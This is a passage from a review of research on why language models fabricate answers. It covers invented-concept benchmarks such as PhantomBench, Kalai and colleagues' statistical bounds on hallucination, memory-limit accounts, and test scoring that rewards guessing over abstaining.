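The simplest test of whether unfamiliarity is enough to make models fabricate is to ask them about subjects that barely appear in their training text or do not exist. If it is enough, they should fabricate about these subjects however the question is worded, and different models should do so at roughly the same rate.

### Rarity lowers accuracy

Researchers first established that models are less accurate on rare subjects. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Accuracy rose with the count, and they report both correlational and causal evidence for the link. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built the question set PopQA from the database Wikidata. They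 used a subject's popularity as a proxy for how often people discuss it on the web. Models again did worse on obscure subjects.

Neither result shows whether a model abstains when it lacks the answer. Some newer studies don't either, because they gave models no way to abstain. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked three models who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. They used citations as a proxy for exposure, after checking that highly cited papers appear more often in two open training corpora. Their error rate, which counts both invented and missing names, exceeded 98% for papers with at most two citations. For the most cited papers, it fell to 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the prompt allowed only a list of names, so a model that had learned none of the names could only make some up. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*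 (2025) found a similar link between citations and accuracy in GPT-4.1, also with an output format that effectively ruled out "I don't know".

Language models contain some rare facts. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o four possible author lists to choose from, it scored 79% on the least-cited papers after a correction for lucky guesses. The score dropped but stayed far above chance when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, so some of the 79% may come from matching names to a field of research.

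*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 5,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia and recorded when they abstained. Its figures give conditional fabrication rates of 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, 91% for Mistral 7B and 91% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 53% of the questions correctly and Llama only 9%, but when GPT-4o lacked the answer, it nearly always gave a false one. On the most obscure pages, the Llama and Claude models abstained more often, while GPT-4o tended to give more false answers.

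In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had the same measured breadth of knowledge, each describing 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama fabricated descriptions of about 30% of the subjects, compared with about 59% for Gemma, because Llama abstained more often.

### How PhantomBench works

Real but obscure subjects are imperfect test material because a model may have read about them. To avoid this problem, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 concepts for *PhantomBench*: 36,901 technical terms and 25,510 names of events, creative works and places.

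A program built the invented terms from real medical, scientific and legal vocabulary. It cut real words into pieces and joined the start of one to the end of another, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words in a real term with these new words, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events and other names, it joined a phrase common in a category, such as "Battle for", to a rarer piece of another name to make "Battle for Wagner".

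Some of the invented names turned out to exist. The program therefore searched for each one, in four styles of capitalization, in Dolma, an open corpus of more than 2.6 trillion tokens from 3.4 billion documents. Of 109,573 candidates, 28% appeared at least once and were dropped. Jung and Gonen then removed some of the names built on overused patterns.

An exact search can miss a concept that exists under a slightly different spelling. In a sample of 2,260 concepts, a web search flagged 4.6% as real, and 6.9% had a close variant in Dolma. Leaving out either group barely changed the results.

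Each model then answered four kinds of question about each concept: whether it exists, what it means, and the date and place associated with it. Only the first kind leaves open whether the concept is real. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classed a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, questioned the premise, asked for context or openly answered about something else. On 120 replies that four people had also labelled, Gemini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

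No factual description of a non-existent concept can be right, so the share of replies that did not abstain is also the conditional fabrication rate. This rate probably understates the amount of false text, because Jung and Gonen found false claims about related subjects in 11 of the 64 abstentions they read closely. When asked about a "Delta Air train crash", for example, Qwen 3 8B replied that there seemed to be no such event, then described another incident that had not happened either.

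### The same concepts, very different rates

The table shows how often six open models fabricated on the full benchmark. The percentages are averages over 17 categories of concept.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
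| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |
| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 25.1% |

As in the fine-tuning experiments by Kang and colleagues, unfamiliarity was not enough to produce fabrication. Llama abstained on more than 90% of questions about things that do not exist, while Gemma 3 fabricated ten times as often as Llama about the same things. Fabrication also depended on the question's wording. Across the six models, asking what a concept means produced twice as many fabrications as asking whether it exists, although the concept was equally unfamiliar both times.

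The models were trained on different data, so a concept missing from Dolma could be present in Gemma 3's private training data. This is less of a concern for OLMo-7B, whose developers pretrained it on the version of Dolma that Jung and Gonen searched. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), which studies how often training text mentions an entity, concentrates on OLMo models for the same reason and describes how much Dolma overlaps with the Llama and Qwen data as unknown. But thousands of randomly assembled names are unlikely to be common in one company's data and absent from the web at large. Private data also can't explain the effect of wording, because each model's training stays the same from one question to the next.

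Jung and Gonen tested 23 models in all, many of them on smaller samples. Larger models were not reliably better. When Qwen 3 models were asked for the place of an invented event, work or location, their fabrication rate fell from 33% at 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to 16% at 14 billion, then rose to 43% at 32 billion. On the same questions, Llama's rate rose from 4% at 8 billion parameters to 36% at 70 billion. However, the two Llama models come from different releases, and *HalluLens* suggests that this matters a great deal. In that paper, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 treated 41% of invented species and medicines as real, compared with 67% for Llama 3.3 at the same size.

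Newer commercial models did no better on the meaning of invented terms. Gemini 2.5 Flash fabricated in 33% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 37% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 42%.

Models that reason before answering rarely claimed outright that an invented term existed, but they often explained what it meant. A version of DeepSeek-R1 gave such explanations in 67% of cases, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in 55% at its low reasoning setting. The rate for GPT-OSS fell to 41% at the medium setting, but this improvement is hard to interpret because Jung and Gonen excluded the fifth of replies that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The reasoning models also differ from the others in many ways besides reasoning.

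Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, fabricated about invented medical terms in 47% of cases, compared with 90% for the ordinary model of the same size. BioMistral fabricated more often than the Mistral model it was built on (76% versus 67%), and the legal model SaulLM did so much more often on legal terms (90% versus 64%). If distance from the training data were the main cause, extra training in a field should have reduced fabrication about that field in all three models.

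### Invented, rare and common subjects

People seldom ask about things that do not exist, so it matters whether a model's behaviour on invented subjects predicts its behaviour on rare ones. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented concepts with how often they abstained on rare real concepts (at most 15 appearances in Dolma) and common ones (at least 500). They made 64 comparisons, covering eight models and four kinds of question, with terms and names treated separately. Abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with those on rare concepts and at 0.306 with those on common ones.

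The models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare concepts. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five types, such as expressing uncertainty or suggesting a typing error, and used total variation distance to compare the mix of types for each group of concepts. The median distance between invented and rare concepts was 0.09. Common concepts were more than 0.4 from either group. OLMo-7B, for which the corpus counts are most meaningful, showed the same pattern.

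If a model usually abstains on questions about invented subjects, it will probably abstain on similar questions about rare ones. But this correlation is across models and kinds of question, not individual concepts, so it does not show that a concept mentioned three times draws more fabrications than one mentioned fifteen times. The correlation could also hold even if the overall rates for rare and invented subjects differed.

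*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used the same question templates for invented artworks and research papers and for real but little-known ones. Models abstained more on the invented items and fabricated more about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an obscure real item leaves some trace in the training data, so a guess has a chance of being right, whereas an invented one leaves nothing consistent to build on. Still, if greater unfamiliarity always meant more fabrication, models should have fabricated more about the invented items.

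A model can also fabricate less about invented subjects because it abstains often in general. Most of the models in PhantomBench abstained more on invented concepts than on common ones, so they did distinguish between them. But the three that fabricated least, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more than the other models on common concepts. This fits the *HalluLens* results, in which Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of questions about real Wikipedia pages.

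Such general differences persist in much newer models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Even with the correct answer among the options, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average.

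General caution doesn't fully explain how often a model fabricates, because the same model can behave very differently on two sets of invented names. Qwen 2.5 7B fabricated in only 9% of cases on PhantomBench, but in *HalluLens* it accepted 64% of invented species and medicines as real. The two tests used different names, prompts and judging methods.

### Names made of familiar parts

All these tests assume that an invented name is unfamiliar to the model. The phrase "entermolecule chemistry" is new, but "chemistry" is a real word and "entermolecule" resembles many others. A defender of the distribution-shift explanation could argue that the model's hidden states for such a name are close to those for real chemical terms. The concept would then be missing from the corpus but still in-distribution for the model.

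PhantomBench provides some support for this. Models fabricated slightly more about names that looked plausible, whether plausibility was measured by the probability a language model gave the name or by the name's closeness to the real concept it came from. The correlations were only about 0.2, but all seven open models in that analysis showed the same tendency.

*HalluLens* found a bigger difference between two kinds of invented name. The names of its species and medicines mixed words from real names, while language models made up the names of its businesses, events and products from scratch. All 13 models tested treated the mixed names as real more often than the others. For GPT-4o, the rates were 66% and 19%. The subjects differ too, and models may be more likely to describe a species with a Latin name confidently than a bookshop.

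The best models, at least, fabricate less often about invented people. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures how well models recognize real people and their work, and it uses fictional researchers, founders and papers to estimate how much guessing could raise the scores. Leading models almost always declined to recognize the fictional ones, while smaller open models were more likely to make something up. Fictional papers scored a little above zero because a descriptive title reveals the topic. A person's name reveals much less than a title or a term can, which may partly explain why even recent Gemini models so often explained the terms in PhantomBench.

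This evidence makes the reply more plausible but doesn't support the simple version of the distribution-shift explanation. If models fabricate most when a name resembles real ones, fabrication increases as the input gets closer to the training data, which is the opposite of what that version predicts. The names most likely to lead to fabrication would be those familiar enough to suggest an answer but too obscure for the model to have learned one.

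Examining the hidden states is a more direct check. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) gave four Polish Bielik models the names of famous, obscure and invented athletes. He measured how widely activity was spread across each model's units just before it began to answer. This measure separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.946, and famous athletes from obscure real ones with an AUROC of at least 0.971. The second result is more useful because oddities in made-up names can't explain it. Obscure and invented athletes were harder to tell apart, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82.

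The models represented the invented names as unfamiliar, much as they did obscure real names, but answered anyway. Two thirds of the 2,520 replies about athletes concerned people who were obscure or did not exist, yet only two replies were refusals and one was hedged. A model can therefore represent a name as unfamiliar and still fabricate about it almost every time. The study is small, with 42 names in each group, and covers only one family of models. Its prompt also asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged abstention. The results don't establish that Gemma 3 also represents the invented terms in PhantomBench as unfamiliar.

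### What the question asks for

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used only invented subjects and varied what they asked about them. Their test has 15 relations, such as the constellation of a star, the country of a landmark or the chief executive of a company, with 200 questions for each. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling played no part.

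They suspected that some relations are regular enough for a model to work out a plausible answer without having a stored fact. To measure this, they took real examples of each relation and looked for a single formula that turns the hidden state of a subject, $s$, into that of the answer, $o$:

$$\hat{o} = W_r s + b_r$$

The weights $W_r$ and constants $b_r$ are the same for every subject of relation $r$. They then checked, on examples they had held back, how much closer in direction the formula's output was to the true answer than the subject itself had been:

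$$\Delta\cos = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\right]$$

A high score means the relation is close to linear. In one example, the constellation relation scored 0.92 and the chief executive relation scored 0.62. When asked to name the constellation of the invented star Bolo-03459, a model answered "Scorpius".

The models fabricated more on the more linear relations. Across the 15 relations, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.84 for the four models in the main test, and it remained when Lu and colleagues accounted for the length of the names and their resemblance to names of real things. An audit against Wikipedia and Wikidata raised no concern about 2,995 of the 3,000 questions.

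The unfamiliarity of the subjects doesn't easily explain this, since all of them were invented. Questions about constellations may be more common in the training data than questions about chief executives, though Lu and colleagues couldn't measure that. But this would again mean that the more familiar kind of question produced more fabrication. They also haven't shown that linearity is the cause. There are few constellations, and a model might be more likely to guess when there are few possible answers, although their controls suggest that linearity matters beyond this.

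Jung and Gonen propose nearly the opposite. They found more fabrication on questions about a term's meaning, origin or uses than on questions about its date or place, and suggest that open questions allow a wider range of plausible answers. Both ideas could be right for different kinds of question, but neither study tested its proposed mechanism directly.

The framing of a request also affects how often models fabricate. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) planted non-existent entities in programming tasks. Models fabricated in 64% of cases when the prompt presented the task as routine work on internal documentation, which was 21 percentage points more than when it posed the task as a question (95% interval 8 to 34 points).

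### Experiments that control what a model reads

Corpus counts can only estimate what an existing model has read, so some researchers write the training text themselves. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) further trained existing models on biographies about pairs of people linked to the same two institutions. One person in each pair appeared often with the first institution and rarely with the second, and the other person showed the reverse pattern. The experiment varied the strength of this imbalance while keeping the number of sentences about each person fixed, and it restarted from the same model each time.

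Shifting the balance changed which of the two people the model preferred as the answer to a later question, which is good causal evidence that exposure affects answers. However, the training text contained equally much about both people, so the mistakes this effect can produce come from one association being stronger than another, not from unfamiliarity with either person.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trains a model on the biographies of 64,000 made-up people and then tests it on others who were not in the training data. With no information about a new person, the model does best by guessing according to how common each value is. If its error is larger than this guess would produce, it is too confident in particular false values. The test distinguishes misplaced confidence from a lack of knowledge without any assumption about what was in the training data.

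*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) also uses invented biographies and controls how many of them appear only once in training. It measures how often the model writes false biographies and how far its probabilities differ from the true probabilities. None of these three experiments measures abstention. They can therefore show how exposure changes the answer a model favours, but not whether the model would give that answer if it had also learned to reply "I don't know".

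## Why next-word training produces false statements without distribution shift

Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model can be expected to fabricate even when it is questioned only on the kind of material it learned from, so fabrication does not require unfamiliar input. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors and many abstentions. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match the training text in a certain weak sense, and that some facts follow no pattern from which a model could work them out.

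Birthdays are the standard example of such facts. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn.

### Using a language model as a classifier

The proof compares writing true statements with a task that is in a sense easier, telling true statements from false ones. Take a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into valid statements $V$ and errors $E$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that gives no probability to errors. The trained model has its own distribution $\hat{p}$, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors:

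$$\text{err} = \hat{p}(E)$$

Now imagine a test set in which half the items are valid statements, sampled from $p$, and half are errors, picked evenly at random from $E$. A classifier has to label each item as valid or not. Any language model can do this without further training. The rule is to label a statement $x$ valid if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and to reject it otherwise. The share of items this rule gets wrong is the misclassification rate, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"). Kalai and colleagues prove that

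$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. If $T$ is the set of statements above the threshold, then $\delta = |p(T) - \hat{p}(T)|$, the difference between the probabilities that the training text and the model give to that set.

Suppose there is a single person, with one true birthday and 364 false ones. A model that has learned nothing about the date gives each day a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the true one, which makes up half the test set, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. No date has a probability above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate of 364/365 is also 99.7%.

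The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are false statements that it accepts. Each one makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test set, but the model writes it with probability greater than $1/|E|$. These statements therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

Below the threshold, the mistakes are true statements that the classifier rejects. Let $B$ be the set of statements below the threshold. Twice this part of the misclassification rate equals $p(B)$, the share of the training text that falls in $B$. The model must give $B$ a total probability of at least $p(B) - \delta$. The true statements in $B$ account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest, at least $p(B) - \delta - |V|/|E|$, falls on false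 statements. Adding the parts above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

The proof does not depend on how the model works inside or on whether it writes one token at a time. The version with questions has the same form, except that the ratio becomes the largest number of valid replies to any question divided by the smallest number of false ones.

### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

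The bound is informative only if $\delta$ is small. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the training text, which is high when the model gave a low probability to text that did occur. Suppose 60% of the training text falls in $T$ but the model gives $T$ a probability of 70%. Scaling down the model's probabilities for everything in $T$, and scaling up the rest to compensate, would then reduce the loss. If $s$ is the scaling factor and $\hat{p}_s$ the adjusted model, $\delta$ is exactly the steepness of the loss at the point of no adjustment:

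$$\delta = \left| \frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s)\Big|_{s=1} \right|$$

A large $\delta$ therefore means that a very simple change would improve the model, and training tends to make such changes if the model is flexible enough. A small $\delta$ is a modest requirement, since a model that gives every statement the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero without having learned any language.

There is good evidence that pretrained models are calibrated in stronger senses too. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was closely calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested open-ended questions. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the most common answer's share of the replies matched how often such answers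 were right. Across more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

The kind of post-training seems to affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies were better calibrated than a version that had also learned from people's or other models' preferences between replies. Such preference training does not use the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Base models also lost their calibration on maths problems when they reasoned step by step. Nakkiran and colleagues expected this, because their explanation applies only when a model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed.

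### Working the bound for birthdays

The general theorem does not specify the misclassification rate. The rate is low for spelling, where a learnable pattern separates valid text from errors, and high for facts without a pattern. Kalai and colleagues analyze such facts in their arbitrary-facts theorem, which extends an earlier result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala (2024) to cover questions and abstentions.

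In this setting, each question has one correct answer, picked at random from the possible ones, independently for each question. Each training example contains either the correct answer to a question or an abstention, which never counts as an error. After $N$ training examples, some questions remain unanswered. The missing mass is the probability that the next example would answer one of them.

Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from examples that occurred exactly once. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next sighting has roughly a one in five chance of being a new species. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, plays the same role for facts. The facts that appear once indicate how many more never appeared at all, though they need not be the ones the model gets wrong.

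For an unanswered question, a model's probabilities cannot depend on an answer it never saw. Kalai and colleagues therefore imagine that someone picks the correct answer after training has finished. A classifier that accepts every date is then wrong about all the false ones, and a classifier that rejects every date is wrong about the true one. Any mixture of the two also has an expected error rate of one half on that question's items. Twice the misclassification rate is therefore at least the missing mass, apart from chance variation, and with a probability of at least 99%

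$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. Take a singleton rate of 0.20 and perfect calibration. With 100 million training examples, the bound is

$$0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln(10^8)}{\sqrt{10^8}} \approx 0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015 = 0.18$$

Kalai and colleagues also prove that at least one calibrated model does almost as well as this bound permits. The table gives both figures for three training set sizes.

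| Training examples | Sampling term | Every calibrated model errs on at least | Some calibrated model errs on at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The lower bound for one million examples is smaller because it includes a larger allowance for chance, not because less data leads to fewer fabrications. With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the allowance is so large that the bound is negative. As the data grows, the bound approaches the singleton rate, so extra text helps only if it lowers that rate by repeating facts.

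The right-hand column is based on a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the training data. The model abstains as often as the training text does, whether or not it has memorised the answer. When it does answer, it gives the memorised date if there is one and otherwise picks a date at random. If the training text answers 90% of birthday questions and abstains on 10%, the model's conditional fabrication rate on birthdays missing from the training data is about 90%.

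This is why adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough. It makes the model abstain more on everything, including the birthdays it has memorised. The model that Kang and colleagues trained on randomly assigned abstentions behaved similarly.

### The same distribution in training and testing

Fabrication does not require distribution shift. In the arbitrary-facts theorem, training and test questions come from the same distribution, yet the model in the example with 100 million training examples gives false birthdays at least 18% of the time.

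The theorem depends on whether the training data contained the answer, not on how strange the question is, though a defender of distribution shift could still call the unanswered questions unfamiliar. It applies equally to a film star whose name appears in a million documents but whose birthday appears in none, and to someone nobody has written about. A measure of distance based on names or wording would give very different results for the two.

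The theorem doesn't show how much distribution shift adds to the error rate. Kalai and colleagues call the assumption of identical distributions unrealistic and expect higher error rates when it fails, but they don't prove this. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of calibration applies only to in-distribution questions. On questions far from the training text, $\delta$ could be large, which would weaken the lower bound. The actual error rate might still rise, but the theorem could no longer guarantee it.

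### Models that abstain

A miscalibrated model can avoid errors that the bound would otherwise require. Lecture notes from MIT show this with a model that replies "I don't know" to everything. It makes no errors, but the classifier built from it rejects nearly every valid statement, so twice the classifier's misclassification rate is close to 1. The model's miscalibration, $\delta$, is also close to 1, so the two terms cancel in the bound.

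A more useful model would recall every birthday it has seen and abstain on the rest. Suppose the missing mass is 0.20 and the training text always states the date, so that only 80% of the text's probability is on statements above the threshold. The model puts all its probability on such statements, so its $\delta$ is 0.20. This reduces the lower bound to zero, and the model makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues give a similar example, a system that combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator and abstains on anything else. They conclude that fabrication is inevitable "only for base models".

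"Miscalibrated" has an unusual meaning here. A chatbot that abstained exactly when it was likely to be wrong would be an excellent judge of its own knowledge, but it would be badly calibrated by this measure because it would abstain far more often than abstentions appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues accept this, writing that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated".

The theorem therefore explains why a pretrained model produces false birthdays, but not why an assistant does. DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training, and its prompt asked for an answer only if it knew one. It could have abstained without contradicting the theorem. Kalai and colleagues explain why assistants guess with a separate argument, about tests that give no credit for abstaining.

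Miscalibration alone doesn't prevent fabrication, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, work in the setting of the 2024 theorem, where every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. They show that a model that assigns probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly fabricate, whether or not it is calibrated. A larger training set alone can't eliminate these fabrications if the model continues to assign probability to unseen statements. To avoid them, the model has to move that probability to statements in its training data or to abstentions.

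### Invented references and limited memory

Language models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, and the singleton rate does not explain this well. Authors publicise their work, so a publication usually appears several times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Vempala and Kalai concluded in 2024 that pretraining has no statistical reason to cause errors about such repeated facts.

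The later paper suggests that false statements come from poor models, which cannot represent the facts well or have not fitted them well. Its clearest example is a trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it. Such a model makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of", although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is likewise a less reliable store of publication titles than a database. That seems plausible, but it doesn't predict how many references a model will invent.

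Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer a more precise account. They consider a model that has seen every fact, with no errors in the data, and that may reject any statement it hasn't seen. The missing mass is zero, so the singleton argument has nothing to explain. The only constraint is limited memory. They prove that, when true facts are a tiny share of all plausible statements, the smallest memory that will do, in bits per fact, is

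$$\text{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N)$$

where $\mu_K$ is the distribution of the model's confidence scores on facts, $\mu_N$ is the distribution on non-facts, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

If the model accepts every true fact and wrongly accepts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the false ones, it needs $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per fact. Accepting 1% of false statements takes about 6.6 bits, and halving that rate takes one more bit. Since each person has 364 false dates, at a rate of 1% the model would accept between three and four false birthdays per person along with the true one.

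Guo and Li prove that, under the usual logarithmic loss, the best use of limited memory is to be highly confident about every fact and equally confident about some false statements, rather than to forget some facts or become unsure about all of them. They found this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in pretrained models fine-tuned on invented identifiers and real book numbers.

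A stricter confidence threshold would not help much, because it would also reject true facts. The question-answer database in the example avoids errors only because it has room to store every answer exactly. The amount of memory a real model devotes to book titles or birthdays is unknown, but Guo and Li argue that it may be far less than the model's size suggests, because grammar and other regular knowledge take priority during training.

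### Tests of the theorem

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns tested how singletons, calibration and fabrication are related. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, and a film with its director, genre and year, all taken from the film database IMDb. They varied the singleton rate from near zero to 100% by repeating some facts more than others. Each model learned from 10,000 statements and then generated 10,000 of its own.

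As the singleton rate rose, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model should have approached 100%. The gap is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because the models also became less calibrated as the rate rose.

They then fine-tuned two sizes each of two older language models, T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Lower rates led to fewer false biographies. The models generated the same kind of text they had learned from, so these false biographies, like the false film facts, appeared without any obvious distribution shift.

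In a further experiment, Miao and Kearns held the singleton rate at about 28% and changed calibration instead. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which made the model overconfident about them. In the smaller T5 model, miscalibration rose and the fabrication rate fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. This is better evidence than the correlation with singletons, because the facts in the training set did not change.

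The results were less favourable for GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Late repetition increased fabrication in both model sizes, and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%. So the effect of miscalibration depends on where the extra confidence goes, as Das and Srivastava's result suggests.

These experiments support the direction of the theorem more than its exact form. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not check it strictly, because the size of each effect varied between models and datasets. In a training set of fixed size, a lower singleton rate also means fewer different facts for the model to store, so limited memory could produce the same trend. Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original theorem, reviewed the paper for the journal.

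Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. In science, some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. They trained models from two open families to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, while controlling the singleton rates. They then counted the proposals that exactly matched results newer than the models' training data. Higher singleton rates led to more correct discoveries, but the relation weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

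A model that goes beyond its training text can therefore produce new truths as well as fabrications. If its plausible new statements have an average probability $\gamma$ of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods among them is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which is one to one when $\gamma$ is 50% and one to nine when it is 10%. A person's birthday has no such structure, and a guess is right about once in 365 times. The minor botanist's birth year has a little, since the dates of her publications might narrow it to a couple of decades, but most guesses within that range would still be false.

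## Whether rewarding answers over abstentions teaches models to guess

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the guessing by assistants to tests that give no credit for abstaining. Simple arithmetic shows that such scoring favors guessing, but testing whether it made today's models guess requires experiments that change a model's training.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else, including abstaining, scores 0, answering earns $p$ on average. One of the possible answers must be right, so $p$ is above zero and answering always scores higher on average than abstaining. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

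A penalty $L$ for wrong answers changes this. Answering now pays only if

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty $L$ | Answer only if $p$ exceeds | Average score of a guess with $p$ = 60% | Average score of a random birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −8.97 |

A test can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

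### How common tests score "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that appeared on four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Nine give essentially no credit for abstaining. They include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams with no "I don't know" option, and SWE-bench, which marks a software fix as correct or incorrect.

The exception is WildBench, which grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest abstention could therefore score lower than a fabrication.

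Some tests treat abstention differently. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and describes the ideal model as one that doesn't attempt questions it is unsure about. But developers often quote only the accuracy figure. Kalai and colleagues chose the ten tests in their survey for their influence, so the survey covers what developers compete on, not the whole range of tests.

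A test score can't change a model by itself, but developers might use the same scoring as a reward during training or use test scores to decide which models and methods to keep. When OpenAI announced the 2025 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues wrote that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing. Vempala went further in a talk that December, saying that post-training penalizes "I don't know" as much as errors. He also described his work with Kalai and colleagues as "entirely theoretical". The survey can't show which account is right, because it covers public tests and not the rewards companies use in training.

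### Stating the penalty in the prompt

For the 2026 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues added an experiment in which they put the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of the time. Some prompts contained only the question, while others also stated the scoring rule, with penalties equivalent to 0, 1, 3 or 9 points.

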